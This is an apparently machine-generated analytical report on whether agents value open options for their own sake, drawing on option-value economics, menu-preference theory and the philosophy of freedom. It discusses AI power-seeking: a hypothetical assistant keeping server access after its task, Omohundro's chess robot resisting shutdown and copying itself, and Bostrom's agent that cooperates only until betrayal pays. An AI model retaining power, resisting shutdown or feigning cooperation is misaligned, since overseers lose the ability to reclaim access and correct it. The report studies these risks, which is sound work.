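# Whether agents value open options for their own sake, and whether cooperative agents would therefore hold on to power

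## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

An agent values an option for its own sake if it would give something up to keep the option open, even when it expects never to use it. For example, a person who values the option of driving for its own sake would keep her car even if she knew that the trains would always run and that she would always take them. A more ordinary motive is to keep the car in case the trains stop running. Economists and philosophers have theories of both motives. The difference matters in AI safety because people will sometimes want to take back options they have given to an AI system. Many of these options, such as access to a computer, a budget or permission to keep running, are also forms of power, which is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

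Suppose a company gives an AI assistant administrator access to a server so that it can move a customer database. The assistant moves the database, checks the copy against the original and honestly reports two records it could not convert. An engineer then asks it to hand back the access, since the job is over. The assistant keeps the access and replies that it might be better to leave it in place for now.

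Quite different things could lie behind that reply:

- The assistant expects to need the access, because faults in a moved database can take days to show.
- It plans to misuse the access, for instance by copying the customers' data.
- It has misread the request, and thinks the engineer wants to cut off the account that keeps the database running.
- It prefers having the access to not having it, and there is nothing more to the matter.

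A clearer request would fix the misreading, and the plan to misuse the access is a familiar security problem. The expected need and the bare preference are harder to tell apart, because either would lead the assistant to keep something it isn't using without meaning any harm. Here, to "prefer" something means to be disposed to choose it and to give up other things for it, with no implication about feelings.

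### Options, goals and utilities

Stating the problem exactly takes a few terms from decision theory.

- An *option* is a course of action or an outcome that an agent can bring about if it chooses to. While the assistant has administrator access, repairing the database is one of its options. An *unused option* is one that the agent keeps and never takes.
- A *menu* is the set of options among which an agent will later be able to choose. With the access, tomorrow's menu is "repair the fault or call the engineer"; without it, the menu is only "call the engineer".
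- A *final goal* is something an agent pursues as an end, and not as a means to anything else. An agent might, for example, want nothing except to calculate more digits of pi.
- A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better: 10 for a working database, say, and 0 for a ruined one.
- The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action with a 90% chance of the working database and a 10% chance of the ruined one has an expected utility of 9.

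In the definition of an option, "can" refers to what an agent could find and carry out, given its actual abilities. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, imagines a person whom a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. Some strange series of twitches might incapacitate every soldier who saw it, but no human could work out which one. So the person does not have that option in the ordinary sense, and has very little power.

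Utility functions are central to this literature because of an argument about coherence. Omohundro (2009), in the conference talk transcript *AGI-08 Talk*, describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever becoming better off by its own standards. Omohundro infers that a system able to improve itself would remove such flaws and come to behave as an expected-utility maximiser. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is less sure, because an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its incoherence may lose little by leaving it uncorrected.

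Perfect coherence would not settle what an agent cares about. If the description of an outcome includes what the agent was able to do, a utility function can rank "the database works and I have access" above "the database works and I do not". An agent with that function need not have circular preferences or make any other error of reasoning. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* similarly holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. So an agent's intelligence alone does not rule out that it values open options for their own sake.

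### Instrumental and intrinsic value

Something has instrumental value if it is useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Those two phrases can mean different things. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) distinguishes value that depends only on a thing's internal properties, which is what the philosopher G. E. Moore meant by "intrinsic", from value as an end, which it calls "final". Server access matters to the assistant because of its relation to the assistant, so "final" would be more precise. But writers on AI mostly use "intrinsic" to mean "as an end", which is the sense relevant here. The question is also about what an agent values, which is separate from whether options are good in themselves.

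For an option, one can put the distinction in numbers. The *instrumental value* of an option is what it adds to the outcomes the agent expects, through the chance that the agent will take it. Its *intrinsic value* is whatever the agent gives up to have it beyond that amount. Let *p* be the probability that the occasion to use the option arises, *u*₁ the utility of the result if the agent then has the option, *u*₀ the utility if it does not, and *W* the most that the agent would give up, in units of utility, to keep the option. Then

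instrumental value = *p* × (*u*₁ − *u*₀)

intrinsic value = *W* − *p* × (*u*₁ − *u*₀)

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 2% chance of a fault. With the access, it could repair the fault at once, for a utility of 10. Without it, customers would wait overnight for an engineer, for a utility of 5. The access therefore has an instrumental value of 0.02 × (10 − 5) = 0.1. If the assistant would give up as much as 0.4 to keep the access, the remaining 0.3 is intrinsic value. This result depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, the probability the assistant assigns to a fault. An assistant that put *p* at 8% would give up the same 0.4 for purely instrumental reasons, and an observer who didn't know the assistants' beliefs couldn't tell the two apart.

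In the simplest case, *p* is zero, and the option adds nothing as a means because the agent is certain never to take it. Bostrom notes a parallel result for information. Formal models measure the value of information by how much better an agent can expect to do by deciding with it than without it, so information that will never affect a decision has no value. He adds that these models assume knowledge has no final value for the agent. Models that measure a menu's value solely by what the agent will choose from it make the same kind of assumption about options.

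### Use, insurance and the option itself

Saying that an agent "wants to keep its options open" can mean any of three things. The agent may want what a particular option leads to. For example, the assistant knows of a fault and intends to repair it on Thursday, but would lose interest in the access if somebody else repaired it on Wednesday. The agent may instead want insurance against surprises, with no particular fault in mind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, gives the example of a system that manages a company's supply chain and keeps backup suppliers in case of disruption. The suppliers are still a means to an end, even if the system never orders from them. Or the agent may want the option whatever it leads to, and would keep the suppliers even if it were certain that nothing could go wrong.

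Keeping options open as insurance is easy to mistake for valuing them intrinsically. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), a theoretical paper on idealised learning agents, argues that power-seeking can arise "intrinsically" from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep many actions feasible. But it also explains that such an agent prefers states that give it more control because they offer a better chance of discovering valuable strategies later, which is an instrumental reason by the definitions above.

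The dispute over *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, an essay by TurnTrout, is about the same point. He suggests that AI agents might come to prefer power intrinsically, in addition to any instrumental drives. One commenter saw no difference between the two. The commenter argued that a sensible agent facing unpredictable demands would build up savings, or buy a little extra computing power to be safe, even if it could not name a use for them. Another reader sent part of the comment to TurnTrout and posted a paraphrase of his reply, which was that he had in mind an agent that seeks power without a broader plan for it to serve.

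The commenter is right that an agent's failure to name a use for an option is poor evidence that it values the option for its own sake, since nobody who buys insurance can say which accident it will pay for. But we can still distinguish that motive from the wish to be insured by asking what the agent would do if surprises were ruled out, or if keeping the option meant giving up more than its protection could be worth. The two motives lead to different choices in those cases.

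An agent can also have reason to keep its insurance after the task is done. Bostrom considers an agent whose whole goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each test is worth less than the one before, but if testing has no disadvantage for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will go on testing and acquiring the means to test. The assistant could likewise reason that one more look at the database can do no harm. So finishing the job does not by itself remove every instrumental reason to keep the access, though even a modest disadvantage to keeping it soon would.

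### Keeping, getting and cooperating

*Retention* is keeping a capability, resource or permission that one could give up, and *acquisition* is obtaining a new one. In Omohundro's talk, a robot whose only goal is to play chess does both. It retains when it resists being turned off, since it could not play chess while off, and it acquires when it steals resources and breaks into other machines to copy itself. The robot does both for the sake of chess, but another agent might do only one. Our assistant has taken nothing that the company did not give it. Retention may require only inaction, whereas acquisition usually takes effort and is easier to notice, so evidence that a system does not grab new powers is little help in predicting whether it would return old ones.

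Not every agent keeps what it has. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. It no longer needs much information processing, and nervous tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain. An agent with only instrumental reasons for holding a capability should likewise give it up once it is no longer useful but still takes resources to maintain.

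*Cooperative behaviour* is doing the assigned task as the other party wishes, without sabotage or deception in the task itself. An agent can behave cooperatively without having cooperative motives. Bostrom supposes that promoting human welfare is the best way for the agent devoted to the digits of pi to get more digits. It would behave well for as long as that remained true, and turn on people as soon as it expected more digits from destroying them. The server case allows for something less sinister and perhaps harder to detect. The assistant may care that the customers' data are safe, have no hidden plan, and still like having the keys to the servers.

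As TurnTrout points out, an agent that wants power for itself and an agent that wants it temporarily, to finish its assigned task, both take steps that gain power. They behave differently only afterwards, when somebody asks for the power back, so good work on the task would not reveal which kind of agent did it.

### Two questions and a rival explanation

This report asks whether agents value, or could value, open options for their own sake, and whether this would lead otherwise cooperative agents to keep or acquire power. An agent could value options this way and still give up power, because the preference might be faint or the agent might care more about doing as the engineer asks. If a cooperative agent did keep power, that would not establish that it valued options for their own sake, since it could be keeping them as insurance. The motive matters because it affects what the engineer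 can do. If the assistant wants the access as insurance, she can promise to restore it within a minute whenever a fault appears, and if the assistant believes her, it loses most of its reason to hold on. To the extent that it wants the access for its own sake, the promise does not weaken its motive.

The standard explanation of why AI systems would hold on to power is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. It does not rely on intrinsic value. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007; published in conference proceedings in February 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-protection and the acquisition of resources. Bostrom (2012) gave a more general formulation,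 in which attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of realising its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thought "drive" an unhelpful word because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His plainest example of an instrumental value is survival. An agent with a future goal can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, even if it does not value survival for its own sake.

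Bostrom's step from "would help" to "are likely to pursue" has drawn criticism. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the two claims and argues that the second may be harder to establish. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but questions how much it predicts, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. On the other side, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that optimal behaviour tends towards power in environments with certain symmetries.

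All of these works treat power as a means. The rival explanation is that an agent values power or options as ends. TurnTrout argues that training could produce such an agent by repeatedly reinforcing the power-seeking steps that ordinary tasks involve. Both explanations may hold for the same agent. Bostrom observes that agents with human-like motives often seem to place some final value on their own survival, which is also useful to them as a means. He adds that designers could build an artificial agent that places no final value on its survival.

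## Options as insurance: option value and the preference for flexibility

Agents ordinarily keep an option open because they may learn something before they have to choose. Economists have worked out how much this chance to learn is worth in a given case. That value serves as a baseline, because an agent that knowingly gives up more to keep an option open must have some other motive.

### What it is worth to wait

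Suppose a company owns a spare server and is negotiating with two customers, exactly one of whom will sign a contract next week. Each customer would need a different set-up, and the set-up is permanent. The right set-up is worth 10 to the company and the wrong one 0. The company can set up the server today or wait until it knows who has signed.

If both customers are equally likely to sign, choosing either set-up today has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A company that waits will certainly pick the right one and get 10. Keeping both set-ups available for another week therefore adds 5 to the expected utility.

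To put this generally, call each way the world might turn out a *state*, and let *u*(*x*, *s*) be the utility of option *x* in state *s*. An agent that chooses now gets the highest of its options' expected utilities. An agent that first learns the state gets the best option in each state, so it can expect the average of those best results. The *option value* is the difference:

option value = E[maxₓ *u*(*x*, *s*)] − maxₓ E[*u*(*x*, *s*)]

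Here E is the probability-weighted average over the states, and maxₓ is the highest value among the options. The difference cannot be negative, because whatever the agent would have chosen today will still be available next week. The best option in each state is therefore at least as good as that one, so the average value of choosing next week is at least as high as that of choosing today.

| Chance that the first customer signs | Set up today | Wait | Option value |
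|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50%, with no news before the deadline | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the last row the company is as uncertain as it could be, but waiting is worth nothing because the company will know no more when it has to choose next week.

The second row matches the earlier formula for instrumental value, *p* × (*u*₁ − *u*₀). The set-up for the second customer has a 10% chance of being needed and would then improve the result from 0 to 10, so its instrumental value is 1. If an idle server costs the company 2 a week, the company should wait at even odds and act today at odds of 9 to 1. If it waited at 9 to 1, it would either be misjudging the odds or want something besides the contract.

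News is usually less reliable than a signature. Suppose the company will have only a salesperson's guess before the deadline, and the guess is right 80% of the time whichever customer is going to sign. At even odds, following the guess gives an expected utility of 8, so waiting for it adds 3. At odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the first customer, waiting adds nothing. If the salesperson names the second customer, the chance that this customer will sign rises from 10% to about 31%, so the company would still do better to prepare for the first. There is a 10% chance that the second set-up would have been the right one, but keeping it available is worth nothing to the company, because an option's value depends on the chance that the company will take it, which here is zero.

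### Parks, valleys and free evidence

The economist Burton Weisbrod introduced the idea of option value in 1964, in a discussion of public services that people might pay to keep available without being sure they would ever use them. He tied this value to uncertainty about future need, and to services that were hard to replace once gone and could not be stored. Later economists disagreed about whether option value was a separate benefit, and several explained it as a premium that risk-averse people would pay for security.

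People who apply Weisbrod's idea to parks and railways often define option value as what someone would pay to preserve a service despite "little or no" likelihood of using it. The difference between "little" and "no" matters here. Someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of needing a railway could still value it highly if they would be stranded without it. If there is no chance they will need it, the formula gives zero, and a person who still paid would need another reason, such as concern for the other passengers or liking having the railway there.

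Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, took a different approach that does not depend on risk aversion. They asked what difference it makes that people may learn more about the value of wild land when its development cannot be undone. Claude Henry published similar work the same year.

For example, suppose that building a resort in a valley this year would be worth 6. If the planner waits, next year she can either preserve the valley for good or build late, which would be worth only 4. Preservation will turn out to be worth 10 or 0, with equal chances, and surveys over the coming year will show which. If she ignores the surveys, she values preservation at its average of 5 and builds now. If she takes them into account, she expects to preserve the valley for 10 half the time and build late for 4 the other half, so she waits because the average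 of 7 is more than the 6 from building now.

The prospect of learning raises the value of leaving the valley alone from 5 to 7. The difference of 2 is the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. For example, if the planner could demolish the resort next year and get the wild valley back at no cost, she would have no reason to delay building.

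Quasi-option value is close to the value of information, but Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that they are distinct, though the value of information sets a bound on quasi-option value. In the example, the surveys raise the most the planner can expect from 6 to 7, so they are worth 1 to her. The quasi-option value is 2 because it compares waiting with the surveys to waiting without them, which is worse for her than not waiting at all. Some of Hanemann's conclusions need changing when the planner can choose among many levels of development. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, connected this work to Dixit and Pindyck's on business investment, where uncertainty and irreversibility also give rise to a positive option value.

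*Multiple stage stochastic linear programming with multiple objectives* (Hamel and Löhne, 2024) defines the *expected value of perfect information* as the improvement an agent could expect if it made its first decision after learning the uncertain facts. In the server example, at even odds, the company would gain 5 from knowing today who will sign, the same amount it gains by keeping both set-ups available until it knows.

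The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 showing that free information of any quality never lowers an agent's expected utility. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, revises its beliefs by the rules of probability, and has the same options whether or not it gets the information. The proof treats the value of a menu as a function of the agent's beliefs, as does *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (de Oliveira and Mensch, 2026). If *p* is the probability that the first customer will sign, the server is worth 10 times the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Plotted against *p*, this value forms a V, with its lowest point of 5 at even odds and a height of 10 at either end.

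For any menu, a straight line between two points on such a graph never passes below the graph. The agent's possible beliefs after hearing news, weighted by their chances, average out to its old belief, so the average value after the news is at least as high as the value before it. The graph also shows why the salesperson's guess was useless at odds of 9 to 1. The guess would move the company's belief in the first customer from 90% to either 97% or 69%, and both are on the same arm of the V. News has value only if it might move the belief past the middle and so change the decision.

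### When only the ranking of menus is visible

These calculations assume that we can list the states and know what the agent thinks of them. Often an observer can see only which menus the agent prefers. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, asked what an observer can infer from those preferences.

*A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications* (Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique, 2022) introduces Kreps's idea with two characters. Alice knows that she likes *x* best, then *y*, then *z*. She judges a menu by its best item, so all menus that contain *x* are equally good to her. Bob may have Alice's tastes when he chooses, or he may like *y* best. He therefore strictly prefers a menu with both *x* and *y* to a menu with either alone. People who knew their future tastes and cared only about what they would get would not rank menus as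 Bob does. Kreps took a preference like Bob's as a sign of uncertainty about future tastes.

He considered agents that can rank all the menus made up from a finite set of options, and whose rankings satisfy two axioms:

- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu that it contains.
- If adding the options in B to menu A gains the agent nothing, then adding B to A together with any further options C also gains it nothing.

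The first axiom is the *preference for flexibility*. Under the second, for example, if tofu adds nothing to a menu of fish, it also adds nothing to a menu of fish and steak. The reasoning is that tofu added nothing because the agent would like fish at least as much under any taste it might have, and adding steak doesn't change that. The second axiom excludes an agent that cares only whether a menu has at least three dishes, because tofu would add nothing for that agent in the first case but something in the second. An agent that simply counts its options, however, satisfies both axioms.

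Kreps proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it ranks menus by a formula of the form

*V*(A) = Σₛ max{*u*(*x*, *s*) : *x* ∈ A}

Each *s* now stands for a taste that the agent might have when it chooses from the menu. The value of menu A is the sum, over all tastes, of the utility of the best item in A according to that taste. For example, suppose there are two possible tastes. Under the first, fish is worth 4 and steak 1; under the second, fish is worth 1 and steak 2. A menu of fish alone is worth 4 + 1 = 5, steak alone 1 + 2 = 3, and both together 4 + 2 = 6. The agent prefers fish if it can keep only one, but it would give something up to keep both.

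The formula has no separate probabilities, so one can read it as treating the tastes as equally likely. But making a taste twice as likely has the same effect on the sum as doubling all its utilities, so we cannot tell from the ranking alone how likely the agent thinks each taste is.

More surprisingly, the two axioms are enough to supply the tastes. One way to construct them starts by collecting, for each menu, all the options it makes redundant, meaning those the agent would gain nothing by adding. Each collection then defines a taste under which every option inside it is worth 0 and every option outside it is worth 1. These tastes distinguish any two menus between which the agent is not indifferent, and with some further work they lead to a sum like the one above. Because the tastes are constructed entirely from the agent's ranking of menus, the theorem shows only that the agent chooses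 as if it were unsure of its future tastes, though it may not actually be unsure of anything.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, were interested in applying the theory to an agent that knows its picture of the world is incomplete but cannot say what is missing. Such an agent may still act as if it had a list of the ways it could come to feel about its options. This case divided readers of *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, where a commenter defended saving up resources without being able to name a use for them. An agent that does this can fit Kreps's formula without valuing the resources for their own sake. Dekel and colleagues left open whether such an agent really foresees its possible future tastes.

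Their technical objection was that the tastes in Kreps's model are not unique. They gave two lists of possible tastes that both reproduced the same ranking of menus made up of three items, yet had no taste in common. Every taste on the first list made the agent indifferent between some of the items, while none on the second did. So one could not tell from the ranking which tastes the agent had in mind, or how many.

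The remedy was to allow lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu contains fish and a coin toss between steak and tofu, and we add a coin toss between fish and steak. The new toss beats plain fish only for someone who prefers steak to fish, and it beats the toss between steak and tofu only for someone who prefers fish to tofu. If the agent prefers the enlarged menu, one of its possible tastes must rank steak first, fish second and tofu last. By asking about enough menus like this, one can work out the agent's whole list of possible tastes.

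The list is unique as long as every taste on it ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The only conditions are that the agent's ranking of menus is continuous and non-trivial, and that the agent neither gains nor loses from being allowed to toss a coin among the items on a menu. The length of the list then measures the agent's uncertainty about what it will want. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) published a corrigendum because two of the paper's other results needed stronger axioms.

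Menus of lotteries also let theorists drop the assumption that a larger menu is never worse. In the version of the theory that Dekel and colleagues developed for this purpose, some tastes enter the sum with a minus sign. The agent expects that it might have these tastes but would rather not satisfy them, so they give it a reason to get rid of options, while tastes with a plus sign give it a reason to keep options. The signs are unique when menus contain lotteries, whereas with dishes alone the same taste could have a plus sign in one representation of a ranking and a minus sign in another.

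### When a larger menu is worse

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe somebody who in the morning wants a vegetarian lunch but knows that she will crave a hamburger at noon. She may go to a vegetarian restaurant to avoid the craving. She may also go somewhere that serves both and order the vegetarian dish anyway, at the price of some self-control. Their central axiom, *set betweenness*, requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the combined menu should rank no higher than A and no lower than B. With standard assumptions about continuity and lotteries, the axiom leads to the formula

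*U*(A) = max{*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*) : *x* ∈ A} − max{*v*(*y*) : *y* ∈ A}

where *u* measures how good an item is when it is the only one available and *v* measures how tempting it is. Let the vegetarian dish have *u* = 5 and *v* = 0, and the hamburger *u* = 0 and *v* = 2. Alone, the vegetarian dish gives 5 and the hamburger gives 0. With both on the menu, she still orders the vegetarian dish, since 5 + 0 is more than 0 + 2, but she ends up with 5 − 2 = 3. The hamburger has cost her 2 without her touching it. If its temptation were 6, she would give in and get 0, exactly as if it had been the only dish.

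Gul and Pesendorfer allow an option that an agent doesn't choose to make it worse off, but they assume that such an option cannot make it better off. An agent that valued open options for their own sake would violate this assumption, since it would pay to have the hamburger on the menu even if it was sure to order something else. Bob's preferences also violate set betweenness, but for the more ordinary reason that he doesn't know what he will order.

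The set betweenness axiom may be too strict even for temptation, as Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*. Their 2001 paper had already mentioned a person who can resist a sweet snack on some days and a salty one on others, but never knows which craving will come. She could rank "healthy or sweet" and "healthy or salty" above a menu with all three, because the full menu exposes her to both temptations. The axiom forbids this ranking because it places the full menu below both of the menus that make it up.

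Dekel and colleagues give complexity as another reason an agent might prefer a shorter menu, since thinking about a menu takes effort. Suppose the effort of reading about each dish lowers a diner's utility by 0.2, and a twentieth dish would raise the expected utility of dinner by 0.1. A diner who has to read the whole menu is worse off with the twentieth dish, but one who can stop after nineteen is not. De Oliveira and Mensch study agents like the second diner, which decide how much information to acquire before they choose, and hold that flexibility is "never harmful" to them. Such an agent can always ignore the additional options and do what it would have done with fewer.

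One of their axioms is related to Kreps's second but weaker. It implies that if two menus are each only as good as the options they share, combining them gains the agent nothing. Some agents that have to pay for information violate this axiom. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and finding out which is right costs 6. One bet wins 10 if the first answer is right and loses 10 if the second is, and another bet does the reverse. An agent that can only take the first bet or stay out gains nothing from the bet, because finding out the answer first would bring it 5 on average, which is less than the 6 it would pay. The same is true of the second bet alone. If both bets are available, finding out the answer guarantees a win of 10, which leaves the agent 4 ahead. So an option that adds nothing to the current menu can still be worth keeping for instrumental reasons if the agent expects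 the menu to grow.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, consider agents that expect somebody to judge their choices with hindsight. In their example, a physician treats two equally common types of patient. An established treatment is worth 10 for the first type and 1 for the second, and a standard treatment is worth 5 and 6. She gets a report on each patient's type that is right 60% of the time, so she uses the established treatment when it points to the first type and the standard one otherwise. Her expected result is 6. If she knew each patient's type, it would be 8.

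An experimental treatment, worth 14 for the first type and −2.5 for the second, would raise her expected result to 6.5. It would also raise the hindsight standard to 10, and so widen the gap between what she can expect to achieve and what a critic could say she should have achieved from 2 to 3.5. If *I*(A) is the expected result of choosing from menu A with the information she has, and *H*(A) is the result with perfect hindsight, then she values the menu at

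*V*(A) = *I*(A) − *K* × (*H*(A) − *I*(A))

where *K* measures how much the scrutiny matters to her. Her guideline's two treatments are worth 6 − 2*K*, and all three are worth 6.5 − 3.5*K*. Once *K* is more than one third, she would rather not have the experimental treatment available, although she would use it, and use it sensibly, if it were.

This agent does not always prefer a larger menu, but it meets a weaker condition that Cheung and Wang call *conservatism*. An added option never makes a menu worse if, in every state, something already on the menu would have been at least as good. Suppose a cautious treatment were worth 7 for the first type and 5 for the second. The physician's critics could never say in hindsight that she should have chosen it, since the established treatment is better for the first type and the standard one for the second. But after a report that points to the second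 type, the cautious treatment has an expected value of 5.8, against 5.6 for the standard treatment, so adding it improves her decisions.

Cheung and Wang point out that the formula is the same whether the critic is a court or the physician's own regret. They also prove that an agent's ranking of menus does not generally reveal both how good its information is and how much scrutiny matters to it, because a better-informed agent under heavier scrutiny can rank menus just like a less informed one under lighter scrutiny. An observer who also sees what the agent then chooses can work out both, provided the ranking violates the preference for flexibility somewhere. Other recent models use a different standard of comparison. Cheung and Wang compare an informed choice with what the agent would have chosen with perfect hindsight, while Pennesi (2026), as they describe it, compares it with what the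 agent would have chosen before getting any information.

Options can also hurt an agent because of how other people respond to them. For example, a negotiator who cannot make a concession can sometimes get a better deal.

### Options that the agent will never take

In the standard model, none of these complications arises. The agent judges a menu solely by the expected utility of what it will choose from it. Suppose that option *z* is on menu A and the agent is certain never to take it, because whatever it may learn, something else on the menu will be at least as good and the agent will take that instead. Then removing *z* leaves the best available utility unchanged in every case that has any chance of arising, and so leaves the average unchanged:

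*V*(A without *z*) = *V*(A)

So *z* is worth nothing, however good it would be in circumstances the agent has ruled out. An agent of this kind would give it up for any benefit at all.

Being certain that an option will never be taken is a strong condition, and whether an agent can meet it depends on its other options. Someone with two identical keys to a house can throw away either one at no loss, because she still has the other, but not both. The standard model does not fit an agent that would give something up to keep an option it knows it will never take and for which it has a good substitute.

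## Freedom of choice as a good in itself

Many philosophers and some economists think that some options are valuable even to people who will never take them. They disagree about whether options matter in general or only particular ones do, and, if options matter in general, about how to compare two sets of them.

### Fasting and starving

The economist Amartya Sen compares a person who fasts with a person who starves. Both go without food and may be equally hungry, but the one who fasts could eat and chooses not to. If somebody took her food away, she would be as hungry as before but no longer fasting. Sen thinks this can be a loss, because the process of choosing can be part of what a person achieves. He therefore includes that process in the description of the outcome, so "going hungry when there was food" and "going hungry when there was none" are different outcomes, and a person can reasonably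 rank one above the other.

The food matters here even if the person is certain that she will not eat it, so its value is not as insurance against her changing her mind. But the example concerns one particular option. If she has bread and soup and somebody takes the soup, she is still fasting, so the example gives no reason to think that two unused options are better than one.

Carter (1999), in *A measure of freedom*, defends the more general claim that freedom has *non-specific value*, meaning value that does not depend on the value of being free to do specific things. He says in an interview, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Costella, 2021), that liberals generally treat freedom as an independent standard for judging societies and do not define it in terms of other goods such as well-being. They want people to have more freedom, or equal freedom, as well as specific freedoms, such as the freedom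 to worship or to travel. Carter infers that we cannot measure freedom by weighting each option by its value, because the weights would leave out freedom's non-specific value.

Non-specific value can be instrumental rather than intrinsic. Money, for example, is useful whatever its owner buys, but only as a means. One of Carter's arguments is that people have reason to want more freedom in general because they do not know which actions will turn out to be valuable. This treats freedom as a means too, as insurance against that uncertainty. John Stuart Mill's best-known arguments for free choice also treat it as a means, since he thought that choosing develops people's abilities and keeps a society varied. Robert Nozick came closer to treating choice as an end when he wrote that people give their lives meaning by shaping them to a plan of their own.

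Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, gives a more direct argument by imagining two contented communists. Vasilij lives under the dictatorship in 1970s Moscow and has no other option, while Rose lives in New York and has nine others. Suppose that being a communist is valuable and the nine other options are worth nothing. Both have the same valuable option, but many people would say that Rose has the better life. If she does, the difference seems to come from the options she doesn't take. However, this intuition may partly reflect the value of her options as insurance, since Rose could leave the party if she changed her mind and Vasilij could not.

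### The case for particular options

In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that additional options can make people worse off. Comparing them takes time and effort, and people become responsible for things that used to be nobody's decision. For instance, once parents can test for a genetic condition before birth, others may blame them for not testing. Dworkin allowed that being recognised as someone who can direct her own life may have intrinsic value, but he denied that this makes each further option valuable.

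Will Kymlicka, another political philosopher, argues that we value the freedom to choose our projects for the sake of those projects. Someone who has married many times has made more choices about marriage than someone who never had reason to question their first choice, but has not had a better life because of it. Kymlicka also discusses Charles Taylor's comparison between London and communist Albania, which banned religion but had few traffic lights. If we counted the acts that each government prevented, Albania might count as freer. Taylor and Kymlicka conclude that we care about which liberties people have, not the total number.

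Pellegrino agrees with them, and objects that non-specific value would lead to a "liberal repugnant conclusion". However good the options on a small menu are, a long enough menu of worthless options would be better. Several of his other objections assume that a menu has only non-specific value, which a defender of Carter can deny. But the repugnant conclusion objection also applies to someone who adds the value of the best option to the value of having many, if every further option adds the same amount.

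He proposes instead that freedom enables other things to have value but has none itself. For example, a career might be worth more because a person chose it freely, even though the careers she turned down added no value of their own. This also fits Sen's example, since a person who goes hungry is fasting only because there is food in the kitchen.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

Anyone who thinks that options in general have value needs a way to tell which of two menus offers more of it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking menus by the freedom they offer:

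- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: all menus with only one option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- *Strict monotonicity*: a menu of two different options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three axioms, the ranking by number of options, which they themselves call "naive". We can see why with three ways to travel to work: train, bus and car.

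1. By the first axiom, the three menus with one item are equal.
2. Since "train" and "bus" are equal, independence allows us to add the car to both, so "train or car" equals "bus or car". The same argument works for the other pairs, so all menus with two items are equal.
3. By strict monotonicity, "train or bus" offers more freedom than "train". Since all the pairs are equal and all the single items are equal, every pair beats every single item.
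4. Adding the car to both sides of that comparison shows that all three together beat "train or car", and so beat every pair.

The same steps extend the result to menus of any finite length.

These axioms are about how much freedom a menu offers, not how much an agent would give up for it. By the first axiom, a menu containing only a good job offers as much freedom as one containing only a prison sentence, though everybody would care which one they got. An agent that valued only freedom would be indifferent between them. A more realistic agent would value both freedom and the option it expects to choose.

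Ranking menus by counting their options can also be derived without the three axioms. Suppose we assume only that a menu is better than any smaller menu it contains. This principle does not tell us how to compare "train" with "bus or car", because neither menu contains the other. In *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2023) looked for the complete ranking that departs least from this principle. To compare two rankings, they took every collection of menus an agent might have to choose among and counted the menus that one ranking leaves unbeaten and the other does not. The distance between the rankings is the total across all collections. They proved that ranking menus by number of options is closer to the principle than any other complete ranking.

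The result depends on how we measure the distance between rankings. A more common method is to count the pairwise comparisons on which two rankings disagree. Suppose the only options are a train and a bus. The containment principle does not compare having only the train with having only the bus. Ranking by the number of options adds two claims, that each is at least as good as the other. A ranking that puts the train strictly first adds only one, so by this method it is closer to the containment principle. Nishimura and Ok warn against taking their theorem as a reason to count options in practice, since people often have reason to treat some options as more significant than others.

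### Red cars and bad options

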